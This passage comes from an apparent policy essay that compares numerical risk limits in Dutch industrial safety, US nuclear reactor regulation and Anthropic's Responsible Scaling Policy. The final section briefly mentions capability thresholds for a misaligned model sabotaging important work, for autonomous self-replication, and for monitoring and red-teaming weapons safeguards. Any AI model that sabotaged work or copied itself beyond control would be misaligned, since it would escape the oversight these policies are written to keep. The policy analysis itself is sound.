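| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion years | 10⁻⁶ |

Under the Dutch line, the entry in the last column falls by a factor of ten each time the accident becomes ten times as deadly. A site whose only possible accident kills 100 people is therefore allowed a tenth as many expected deaths as one whose only possible accident kills 10. Under a line of slope −1, like the one drawn for Canvey Island, every entry would be the same.

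The imaginary plant easily passed the British test but fails this one. Dutch "external safety" rules do not protect a plant's own workers, so this comparison assumes that everyone killed by the fire and the toxic cloud is outside the fence. At 10 deaths, the plant's frequency is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is 10% above the limit of 10⁻⁵. At 100 deaths, it is 10⁻⁶, which is ten times the limit of 10⁻⁷.

To comply, the operator would have to make the cloud ten times rarer. The frequency at 10 deaths would then be 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, still 1% over the line, so the fire would have to become slightly rarer too. These changes would reduce the plant's expected deaths by less than 8%, because most of them come from the burst pipe, which kills one worker at a time and which the line does not cover.

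Pieter van Geel, the state secretary for the environment, explained the square in a letter to the lower house of parliament, *Vierde Nationaal Milieubeleidsplan* (2006), arguing that larger accidents disrupt society out of proportion to their size, so an accident with n times as many deaths should be n² times as rare. Ale gives a related argument from utility theory, in which the probability of a loss has to fall more than proportionally as the loss grows for its weight in the decision to stay the same. Both arguments support a slope steeper than −1, but neither shows that it should be −2, since the American reactor committee's coefficient of 1.2 would also fit them.

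The Danish Environmental Protection Agency nevertheless found that European practice was converging on a line with the same starting point and slope as the Dutch one, though Britain was evidently an exception.

Another weakness of the line is that it applies to each site separately. Two advisory councils told the Dutch government that this is unequal treatment, because a filling station gets the same allowance as a chemical complex with many installations. The environment ministry, Ministerie van VROM, repeated the criticism in a report on mapping group risk. A company could also gain by dividing a complex into two legal sites, each with its own allowance. *Groepsrisico chemie sterk afgenomen*, the ministry's survey of chemical sites, lists the splitting of companies among the problems of interpretation. A limit per site also does not control the national total, a problem that HSE had also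 met with nuclear power stations.

### From a limit to an orientation value

During the 1990s the group-risk line became an "orientation value". A municipality or province could approve a plan that exceeded the line if it explained why. The government confirmed in its 2001 national environmental plan that it would not make the line a legal limit, and Van Geel defended that decision again in 2006.

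The national government wanted this change, which gave local authorities room to build. A binding limit on group risk would have blocked some housing, offices and shops near railways and chemical sites, even where a town badly needed them. Van Geel wrote that shortage of space and economic interests could lead local authorities to decide differently about two places with the same group risk, and that the state would not intervene in those decisions.

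He also argued that a death toll was too narrow a basis for the decision, and that local politicians should consider injuries, material damage, whether people could escape, and whether the emergency services could cope. The Health Council had made a similar complaint about single figures in its 1996 report to ministers, *Risk is more than just a number*.

This is a reasonable argument for considering more than the line, but it doesn't justify having no upper limit. HSE also considered other factors, and it still treated some risks as intolerable. The Dutch decision meant that no level of group risk obliged a local council to say no.

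In practice, many officials kept treating the orientation value as a strict limit, which Van Geel complained about. But when the government later evaluated the duty to explain, it told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that local group risk seemed to be rising despite the duty, though the rise might have been larger without it. It also said that national measures, such as a new freight railway and changes at LPG stations, were helping to reduce the risk. According to the title of the ministry's survey, group risk from chemical sites had "fallen sharply". Both findings can be true, because the evaluation also covered other sources, such as railways, and new building near any source puts more people in danger even if the source is no more likely to fail.

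### Enschede and the decree of 2004

On 13 May 2000, a fireworks depot exploded in the city of Enschede and killed 22 people. The Dutch were outraged to learn that it had stood in a densely populated district. The 10⁻³/N² line allows an accident with 22 or more deaths at any one site once in 484,000 years on average. If 1,000 sites were exactly at the line, the country could expect one such accident about every 480 years.

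After the explosion, which killed 22 people, the national government resolved to improve its safety policy, according to *Verantwoording van het groepsrisico*, a student thesis on group risk. The main result was the external safety decree, *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (2004). It made the individual limit of 10⁻⁶ legally binding but left the group line as a non-binding comparison. An authority granting a permit had to state the group risk beside the line's values for 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths, describe possible measures to reduce it, and ask the regional fire service for advice.

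The individual limit applies to the risk at a place, which is the yearly probability that an accident at the site would kill someone who stayed there all the time without protection. Analysts can connect points of equal risk to draw a contour on a map. Inside the 10⁻⁶ contour, the decree prohibited new hospitals, schools and large offices, and most new homes.

For scattered houses, at most two per hectare, 10⁻⁶ was only a "guide value" that authorities had to take into account. In the earlier example of the two chlorine tanks, the limit would have applied to the housing estate, but only the guide value would have applied to the farmhouse. The number of people exposed therefore affected even the limit on individual risk.

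Enforcing the old number at existing sites was expensive, and the decree spread the cost over time. Authorities had three years to bring the risk at homes below 10⁻⁵ and until 2010 to bring it below 10⁻⁶. The minister could postpone or relax the 10⁻⁶ limit for particular areas if a weighty interest required it and the site could not reduce the risk further, but could not allow a risk above 10⁻⁵. The decree did not cover fireworks depots because they had their own rules.

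A binding limit also requires an agreed way of calculating the risk. Different teams assessing the same installation could get results that differed by orders of magnitude. Ale recalls that some of the basic failure rates came from "an afternoon negotiation between experts". The decree required everyone to use the ministry's calculation rules. It also set deadlines of three or five years for reducing the risk if a site turned out to exceed the limit under new rules. Common rules let two engineers draw the same contour, so a builder and a factory owner can both rely on it, although the underlying estimate may still be inaccurate.

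### Ten times higher for airports, earthquakes and floods

Around 2003 the Dutch environmental assessment agency, PBL, reported that at least 37,000 residents were still living with a risk above one in a million (10⁻⁶). About 14,000 of them lived near LPG stations and 19,000 near airports. Policy at the time was to bring everyone below that level by 2010, but the new Aviation Act set its limit at 10⁻⁵, which made the excess risk near airports legal.

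Keeping the 10⁻⁶ limit around airports would have meant removing homes or restricting flights. The government instead fitted the limit to what airports were already doing, while planning for growth at Schiphol, Amsterdam's international airport. The cabinet also proposed a separate policy on group risk for Schiphol, as part of a package covering noise and the airport's development as a national hub. Ale writes in *Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands* (2023) that major accidents and the public's reaction to them have almost always driven Dutch safety policy. Aviation does not fit this pattern well, since the airport limit was more lenient than 10⁻⁶ even though it was set after a cargo plane crashed into flats in Amsterdam's Bijlmer district in 1992.

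In the northern province of Groningen, gas extraction caused earthquakes that damaged thousands of houses, and residents demanded protection. In 2015 a government-appointed committee led by Meijdam recommended that a person's yearly risk of being killed by a collapsing building should not exceed 10⁻⁵, and the government adopted this figure. The aim was to make people in Groningen as safe in their homes as people elsewhere in the country. A limit of 10⁻⁶ would have meant strengthening many more buildings or reducing gas production faster. The adopted limit was ten times as high as the one for people living beside a chemical plant, but it did not weaken any existing protection, because Groningen had no earlier legal limit for earthquakes.

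Floods put far more people at risk than hazardous sites do. After the flood of 1953 killed 1,835 people, a government committee used cost-benefit analysis to decide what water level each dike should withstand. The strictest standard was a level expected once in 10,000 years. Floods can be more frequent than that because a dike can also fail before the water reaches the top. Buschmann's figure of 10⁻⁷ for industry was based on the assumption that the two frequencies were equal.

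Engineers calculated that the dikes' actual chance of failure was often around one in 100 a year, mostly because of weak soil. Large parts of the country had an individual risk above 10⁻⁵. *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands*, a teaching text, gives 10⁻⁵ as the proposed limit for everyone living behind a dike. The standards that took effect in 2017 make this the minimum level of protection, to be reached by 2050.

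A stricter limit on individual risk requires dikes that fail less often. Suppose that 1% of the people in a polder would die if its dike failed. If the chance of failure is one in 100 a year, each person's annual risk of death is 10⁻⁴. Reducing that risk to 10⁻⁵ would require a failure rate of one in 1,000 a year, and meeting the industrial limit of 10⁻⁶ would require one in 10,000.

The teaching text defends the difference partly by arguing that flooding is a more "natural" hazard than a chemical accident. That argument is weak, and the number of people exposed is a better explanation, since it determines how much dike the country would have to rebuild. In a report on flood policy, PBL observed that the Dutch public no longer seemed to see floods as natural and had come to regard them as similar to industrial accidents and plane crashes. It also found that the danger of flood deaths was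 much greater than all known external risks combined.

### Attention areas

The Environment Act, in force since January 2024, keeps the 10⁻⁶ figure for individual risk but changes how group risk is treated. It introduces "attention areas" around hazardous sites, railways, roads and pipelines. These are zones where a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could endanger people indoors unless their buildings give extra protection. Their boundaries depend on how far the effects of an accident reach, and a local council that wants to build inside an attention area has to consider protective measures.

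Pressure for this change had been building for years. The two advisory councils had reported that local politicians found group risk hard to understand, partly because an F-N curve is not a single number and cannot appear as a line on a map. The cabinet told the Tweede Kamer that it broadly agreed with their advice. Keeping the orientation value as the main tool would have left many local councils relying on a graph they could not use. The emergency services wanted the change for a different reason. Van Geel noted that they plan for the accident that might happen and ask whether they could cope with it, while planners had started from its probability.

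Some local decisions still use the older figures. DGMR's *Groepsrisico en transportroutes* (2025), an article by a Dutch engineering consultancy, reports that more municipalities are writing their own policies on when to require protective measures. They now often look at the total group risk, whereas before they looked at how much a plan would change it. Most of these decisions concern railways and pipelines, because their attention areas are long and run through towns that want more housing.

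### The same number in two legal systems

In *Tolerable or Acceptable*, Ale (2005) compared the British and Dutch rules and concluded that the same number, such as one in a million, can mean different things in the two countries, because its meaning depends on the legal, historical and political setting where it was set.

| | Britain | Netherlands under the 2004 decree |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk to the public from a site | 10⁻⁴ a year | 10⁻⁶ a year for most homes |
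| Meaning of 10⁻⁶ | Regulators seldom ask for more | Authorities refuse the plan above it |
| Main duty falls on | The company creating the risk | The authority issuing permits and planning land use |
| Below the upper limit | The company must keep reducing risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate | The plan meets the individual limit, and the authority must account for group risk |

The British ceiling is 100 times higher, but a company that stays below it must still satisfy the ALARP test. The Dutch limit applies as written, so a developer can tell from the risk contour whether a school is allowed, and a neighbour can challenge a permit that breaks the rule. Dutch authorities could also demand further measures through a permit, but the individual limit alone gave a company no reason to reduce a risk of 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.1 × 10⁻⁶. The 1989 policy had provided a reason by setting a negligible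 level, but the 2004 decree did not include one.

Dutch officials knew about the alternative of setting goals for companies and leaving them to show that they had met them. In 2003, while the social affairs ministry was working on risk criteria for workers, it published a report on British experience with this approach (Rimington, McQuaid and Trbojevic, 2003).

Ale was surprised to find that, despite these differences, the two countries ended up with very similar land use and levels of risk. The most likely explanation is that neither country's headline limit reflects actual practice. In Britain, the duty to keep reducing risk brings most sites far below the limit, and HSE advises against significant new development where the risk exceeds 10⁻⁵. In the Netherlands, the stricter limit came with long deadlines, exceptions for important interests and a higher limit for airports.

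## United States: reactor safety goals and their revision since 2025

In August 1986 the NRC adopted two numerical goals for the risk a nuclear power plant poses to people living nearby. An average nearby resident's risk of dying promptly in a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents that Americans face. The risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. The first goal applies to people living within one mile of the site boundary, according to Kadak's *Safety Goals* (2008), a lecture for nuclear engineers at MIT. The second covers people within ten miles.

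In the mid-1980s, about one American in 2,000 died in an accident each year, and about one in 500 died of cancer. Taking 0.1% of each gives one in 2 million and one in 500,000 a year. Both are close to the one in a million a year that British regulators treat as broadly acceptable and the Dutch treat as a maximum.

The 0.1% figure was a judgement, like the 1% in the Dutch argument from children's death rates. Many industry commenters wanted 1%, which would have allowed ten times the risk, and said 0.1% would be hard to achieve.

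Neither number limits how many people one accident may kill. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed a limit on total deaths, based on a comparison with coal. According to the NRC history, the committee's figures were that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10¹⁰ kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large plant generates in a year. The committee proposed that a reactor producing the same electricity should cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths, and preferably fewer than two. In 1986 the NRC kept the comparison without the numbers, asking that the societal risk of nuclear power be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity.

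### From a death rate to an engineering limit

Engineers cannot directly measure a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year at a particular house, so they estimate it in three steps. They estimate how often the reactor core suffers damage, how often radiation then escapes from the containment building, and how likely that radiation is to kill people nearby. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a critique of recent nuclear policy for the AI Now Institute, traces this method to the NRC's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*. The NRC's working limits for the first two steps are about 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for core damage and about 10⁻⁵ for a large early release, meaning a large escape of radiation before people nearby can evacuate.

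Suppose a reactor loses its outside electricity supply once in 20 years. Its backup generators fail one time in 100, and when they do, the operators fail one time in ten to restore power before the core overheats. The frequency of core damage from this sequence is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. A large pipe also breaks once in 1,000 years, and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, which adds 10⁻⁵ a year. If nothing else can damage the core, the total is 6 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Suppose also that the containment fails early in one core-damage accident out of ten, and that the average person within a mile then has a one in 20 chance of dying.

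| Step | Imaginary reactor (per year) | Limit or goal (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Large early release | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Early death of an average neighbour | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Meeting the working limits keeps the risk to neighbours within the safety goals only if the chance that an accident kills a given neighbour is low enough. A release frequency of 10⁻⁵ meets the goal for early deaths as long as the average neighbour's chance of dying in a release is at most one in 20. A core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ meets the cancer goal as long as the accident gives the average person within ten miles at most a one in 50 chance of a fatal cancer. Both chances were lower in NRC studies of American plants, so an operator who meets the working limits can expect to meet the goals. A capability threshold for an AI model could likewise serve as a proxy for a limit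 on deaths, but someone would first have to estimate how often the capability leads to deaths.

The 10⁻⁴ figure comes from the advisory committee's 1980 trial goals, which set it as the target frequency for large-scale melting of the fuel. The committee thought that earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures would make it difficult to demonstrate a much lower frequency with high confidence. It therefore added a separate limit on how often a melted core leads to a large release, so that public safety would not depend only on preventing melting.

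Like the Dutch line, these limits apply to each site or reactor separately. If every reactor were exactly at the limit, the country would average one core-damage accident per century with 100 reactors and one every 25 years with 400.

The goals are not legally binding. NRC staff wrote in 2000 that the 1986 policy was not a regulation, though it had influenced how the agency decides whether to order improvements at existing plants. In 1996 the advisory committee asked for core damage frequency to become a fundamental goal (NRC, 1998). In 2000 the Commission refused to make preventing core damage even a qualitative goal and told the staff to state that safety goals are NRC "goals" and not limits.

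### Three Mile Island and the accident record

The goals grew out of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Within weeks, the advisory committee urged the NRC to consider numerical goals, and two official inquiries later told the agency to explain what level of safety it was aiming for. One of the inquiries, the presidential commission, accused the NRC of concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety, as Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) recount in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a history of attempts to reform the agency. The NRC then focused on supervising existing plants. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978, and operators complained that the many new orders distracted them from running their plants safely.

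Experts also disagreed about whether the estimates were good enough to use. The *Reactor Safety Study* said in its summary that reactor accidents were less likely and less serious than fires, plane crashes and natural disasters. After heavy criticism, the NRC withdrew its approval of the summary. Guerra and Khlaaf note that the study relied on uncertain equipment data and overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing parts. But Longstreth and colleagues report that later analysis found the study had correctly identified the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island and correctly judged that the health effects would probably not be serious.

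The accident record gives a rough test of the 10⁻⁴ limit. American power reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years and have had one core-damage accident, not counting Fermi 1, an early experimental plant near Detroit where two of 103 fuel assemblies melted. At a frequency of 10⁻⁴, the expected number of accidents would be 0.5, so the record is consistent with the limit, but it is also consistent with a much higher frequency. If the true frequency were five times the limit, the chance of seeing one accident or none would still be almost 30%.

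Reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with core-damage accidents at three large power plants: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At a core-damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, one would expect two. Large releases fit less well, since two have occurred and one would expect 0.2 at a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. This record is only weak evidence against the American estimates, because neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima had to meet American limits, Chernobyl had no Western-style containment, and most people near Fukushima left before the worst of the release.

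Fukushima shows a problem with calculating risk one reactor at a time, because a single tsunami wrecked three reactor cores. A calculated accident frequency will also be too low if analysts leave out an event that could destroy the plant. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reports that investigators blamed the cosy relationship between Japan's nuclear industry and its regulator, which had allowed weak safety assessments and poor tsunami projections.

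### The executive order of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The order sets a target of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 gigawatts by 2050. It also requires the NRC to reconsider two ideas behind its radiation rules.

The linear no-threshold model (LNT) assumes that cancer risk is proportional to radiation dose, right down to zero, so no dose is completely safe. The duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a relative of the British ALARP, requires operators to reduce doses even below the dose limits where that is reasonable. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the order stated that LNT and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis" and force plants to protect people against radiation levels lower than those that occur naturally.

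The NRC responded in July 2026 with a proposed rule that accepts only part of this criticism. The agency says it found no suitable alternative to the linear model and will keep using it. It also considered replacing the whole system with fixed doses below which it would treat the cancer risk as zero, but concluded that the evidence does not support such limits. It did propose removing ALARA from its regulations.

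In its proposal, the NRC justifies urgency by citing "global competition" in energy-intensive technologies like AI and a declared national energy emergency. That sentence does not name China, and the NRC summarises the order as seeking to restore leadership in nuclear energy. Trump was more direct about AI, saying the aim was to quadruple nuclear output and supply the data centres behind the AI boom, according to ProPublica.

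Complaints about the rules predate this demand for power. In 2015, three petitions asked the NRC to stop basing its rules on LNT, and in 2024 President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to commit in its mission statement to not limiting nuclear energy unnecessarily. AI therefore helps explain the speed of the revision more than its content. The NRC refers to rivalry with China only indirectly.

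### Which numbers would change

American rules measure dose in rem and millirem (thousandths of a rem). A chest X-ray gives about 10 millirem. The main changes are these:

| | Existing rule | July 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Dose limit for the public | 100 millirem a year | Same, with higher limits possible case by case |
| Dose limit for workers | 5 rem a year | Up to 10 rem in one year if the five-year average stays below 5 |
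| Constraint on radioactive releases | 10 millirem a year | 25 millirem a year, or a higher figure below 100 if the operator justifies it by cost |
| Duty below the limits | ALARA | Precautions that begin at specified doses |

The last row describes what the NRC calls a "graded approach". For example, the NRC suggested that radiation training might start at 100 millirem a year and individual monitoring at 500, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). The proposal's major provisions do not change the 1986 safety goals or the working limits on core damage and large releases.

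The higher constraint on releases matters most to the public. The NRC calculates that it would raise the risk of fatal cancer over 70 years from 0.04 to 0.09 per 100 people. The higher figure averages about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ a year, more than six times the 1986 cancer goal. The risk under the existing constraint is already almost three times the goal. However, the goal concerns the average neighbour, while the constraint concerns the most exposed one, and actual doses are usually far below the constraint.

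All these changes were still proposals in early December 2026, but the Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026). ProPublica reports that the department also rewrote its safety rules for a programme in which about a dozen companies plan to test new reactor designs, and shared the new rules with those companies before making them public.

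In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences use data and analyses from the Energy Department's and the military's demonstration reactors. It was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Applicants must still show that they meet the NRC's own requirements.

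In November the NRC also announced a rule focusing its advisory committee's reviews on novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The same committee drafted the first safety goals. Longstreth and colleagues, who are wary of sweeping reform, had recommended a similar change.

### The case for revision

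Supporters of revision argue first that the evidence on low doses is weak. Most evidence linking radiation to cancer comes from people who received high doses, such as survivors of the atomic bombs. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, so a small increase is almost impossible to detect. If 10,000 people each received 1 rem, the rate implied by the NRC's figures for releases would predict about five extra cancer deaths, on top of about 2,000 that would occur without the radiation. Chance alone could easily change that 2,000 by 40. Cells can also repair some damage, so the real risk at low doses may be smaller than the linear model predicts.

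The NRC puts more weight on how ALARA works in practice. If every dose carries some risk, an inspector can always ask for another reduction, and the agency says people have often applied the rule "without a reasonable stopping point". Operators vary widely in how much they will pay to avoid a given dose, and they generally pay well above the NRC's published value. Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, said in an Associated Press story that ALARA had created a "moving target".

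This complaint has some older support. In a 1994 study that several utilities commissioned, 41% of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution from the NRC for not going along with its requests. But the complaint is that ALARA has no stopping point, and the NRC could set one without abolishing the duty. In 1980 the advisory committee proposed spending up to $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted, which at the risk used above is about $500 for each rem of dose that one person avoids. The NRC says that merely clarifying ALARA would not fix the problem for good. That may be true of new guidance, but it is less obviously true of a binding dollar limit per rem.

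Delay is also part of the case. Longstreth and colleagues report that the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the first reactor got its operating licence six years after its construction permit, while the second, which was affected by the changes made after the Three Mile Island accident, took 13 years. The United States has completed only three new reactors in the last 25 years. Regulation may not be the only cause, since orders for new reactors had slowed before the accident and some experts blame the difficulty of financing such expensive plants.

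Not building reactors can also lead to deaths. By the advisory committee's 1980 figures, replacing a coal plant with a reactor that just met the committee's goal would save at least eight lives for every 10¹⁰ kilowatt-hours, and perhaps almost 200. The NRC similarly argues that ALARA may do more harm by discouraging nuclear power than such low doses of radiation could. This is the best argument for revision, but its strength depends on what the reactor replaces. A reactor built to power a new data centre does not replace a coal plant, although it may replace a gas plant that would otherwise have been built.

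It also depends on ALARA being a serious obstacle to building reactors, but the NRC expects the new rule to save the whole industry only $9.53 million a year. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that this was "quite small" beside annual operating costs, and that workers might demand higher pay if their doses rose. The estimate leaves out benefits that the NRC could not quantify, and the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects the gains to come mainly from companies designing new, smaller reactors.

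### The case against

Opponents reply that the evidence at low doses, though incomplete, favours the linear model. Two large studies of radiation workers, designed to overcome the problem of small numbers, have so far supported a linear relationship between dose and some cancers, even at low doses. Bahadori, who thinks the proposal is broadly consistent with current science, says the NRC failed to acknowledge key studies of this kind. The agency does cite a 2020 analysis, which found that any threshold for these cancers would be no higher than 1 rem, one-fifth of the annual legal dose limit for workers.

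The NRC's earlier decision also weakens its case. In 2021 it rejected the 2015 petitions, explaining that ALARA requires reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. It says this description "remains true today". The agency now gives more weight to problems with how people apply the rule, but it does not claim that new evidence has overturned the model. The biggest change since 2021 was the president's instruction.

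Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the government is discarding established safety principles without tested alternatives, and that talk of an AI arms race is distorting cost-benefit analysis. They think the public should get a clear benefit in return for accepting more radiation, and they see none in reactors that serve only AI companies. AI companies are also investing in the nuclear firms that would supply them, so they have a financial interest in quick approval. Guerra and Khlaaf fear that losing public trust would damage nuclear power's contribution to reducing carbon emissions.

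Guerra and Khlaaf also doubt that faster licensing could deliver the power in time. AI companies want between five and fifty gigawatts of additional power by 2028, but a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. Small modular reactors are supposed to be quicker, but when they wrote, 62 designs were in development and only five reactors were operating. This is a strong objection to relaxing safety rules to meet AI's immediate needs, but it has less force against the order's target for 2050.

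Guerra and Khlaaf also object to using language models to draft licensing documents. Engineers learn whether a plant is safe partly by working out the argument for its safety, and a generated document would let them skip that work.

Several former regulators are more worried about the NRC's independence than about any particular dose. Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, after Hanson spoke publicly about the importance of the agency's independence. ProPublica found that more than 400 people left the NRC in the first year or so of Trump's second term, while about 60 joined. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, said that it was "no longer an independent regulator". Scott Morris, who worked there for more than 32 years, voted for Trump twice and supports building more reactors with less regulation. But he called it dangerous for political operatives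 to be in a position to influence the agency's decisions.

Nieh replies that the dose limits for workers and the public are not changing and that the NRC is only removing ambiguity. The industry also has reason to keep doses low, because work is slower and more expensive where there is more radiation. But Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, points out that people could receive higher doses even if every operator stayed below the cap. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, supports the graded approach but thinks 500 millirem a year is too high a starting point for individual monitoring, and would prefer 100. She also objects to letting workers exceed the annual limit with no limit on their lifetime dose. If the linear model is right, as the NRC still assumes, a worker's risk depends on their total dose.

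## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was the first frontier AI safety policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. Anthropic can change the RSP as soon as its own board approves, whereas the NRC has to publish a proposal and consider comments before it changes a dose limit. Anthropic changed the RSP eight times between September 2023 and July 2026.

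At first, the policy required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards before going further with a model that passed a capability threshold. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, mainly protects against people with modest resources who want to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left the levels above ASL-3 largely unspecified, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

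### Numbers for testing, not for harm

The first version set several numbers for how Anthropic tested its models, but none for how much harm it would accept. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records what happened to those numbers.

The policy included a sixfold safety buffer between current models and the next capability threshold, so that a model would not pass the threshold between one round of tests and the next. Anthropic measured the buffer in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. In an example elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic supposes that effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that pace, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months.

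Anthropic dropped the buffer in version 2.0, in October 2024, because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large it should be. The same version removed a budget of 1% of compute for "elicitation", the work of drawing out a model's best performance. Testers instead had to match the effort they expected from a real adversary. Anthropic also lengthened one of its testing intervals from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led teams to test more often but less thoroughly.

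| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.0, October 2024 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer below a threshold | Sixfold | Informal estimates | None |
| Elicitation | 1% of compute | Match likely adversaries | No figure |
| Regular interval | Tests after three months of improvements | Tests after six months of improvements, or a fourfold rise in effective compute | Risk Report every three to six months |
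| Autonomous replication | Triggers stronger safeguards | Triggers more testing | No separate threshold |
| Automated AI research | No threshold | Significantly advancing AI development | Replacing all research staff at up to five times the cost, or doubling the rate of progress |

Autonomous replication means that a model can copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic first treated this ability as a reason to require stronger safeguards, but in 2024 made it a "checkpoint" that would lead only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought the ability, at the level first considered, required ASL-3 safeguards. A placeholder threshold will probably need correcting, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment.

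The same problem arose in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard just as it activated ASL-3 for the first time. Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard must stop. Anthropic's reason for the exclusion was that would-be weapon makers were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it, which may be right.

### From a limit on absolute risk to plans and recommendations

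Until February 2026, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". This commitment concerned absolute risk and implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. Anthropic never defined "acceptable" as a probability, so it had to rely on capability thresholds instead.

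The promise to pause also had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the versions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception considerably, saying that Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. This competitor clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise as unconditional.

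Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises both as they stood in July.

| A model can | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
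| Stand in for scarce experts in designing new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and warn policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded groups |
| Sabotage important work, if misaligned | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour, and on monitoring | Argue strongly that no sabotage will greatly raise the odds of a later catastrophe |
| Automate AI research | Research better security, log all critical development work, test alignment, and get outside review | Argue strongly that state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe |

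Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage, but it gives no guarantee. For a model that automates AI research, it says it cannot promise any particular level of safety if it acts alone. The policy change weakened Anthropic's promises about future models, most clearly on security. Protection against theft by hostile states, which RAND calls Security Level 4, was one of Anthropic's own future requirements and is now only a recommendation. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

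The policy comes closest to defining harm in its threshold for new weapons, which has also changed. In February the threshold referred to damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Since May it has covered weapons whose consequences could be comparable to COVID-19 or worse, which widens the range of harms. The model it describes changed too, from one that could "significantly help" an expert team to one that could replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps only hundreds. This second change may narrow the threshold. The policy gives no frequency for these harms, so the net effect of the two changes cannot be calculated.

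Anthropic also introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead. The Roadmap lists non-binding public goals. One was to build an internal system that could find ways around its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside hackers in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* list this as completed in October 2026, almost three months early.

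### The competitor appendix

The old competitor clause allowed Anthropic to weaken its strong default safeguards if rivals were careless. Under the new appendix, Anthropic makes weaker commitments by default and strengthens them in three situations.

Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

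If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument for safety, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction. Here too, it will delay if necessary.

If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

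Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are within a few months of each other, and only one rival is careful. Anthropic says it fears this kind of close, uneven race, but the appendix would not require it to delay, because it has no clear lead and not all its competitors have strong safeguards. Anthropic would have to try to copy any cheap and effective measure the careful rival used, but it could keep training and releasing models in the meantime.

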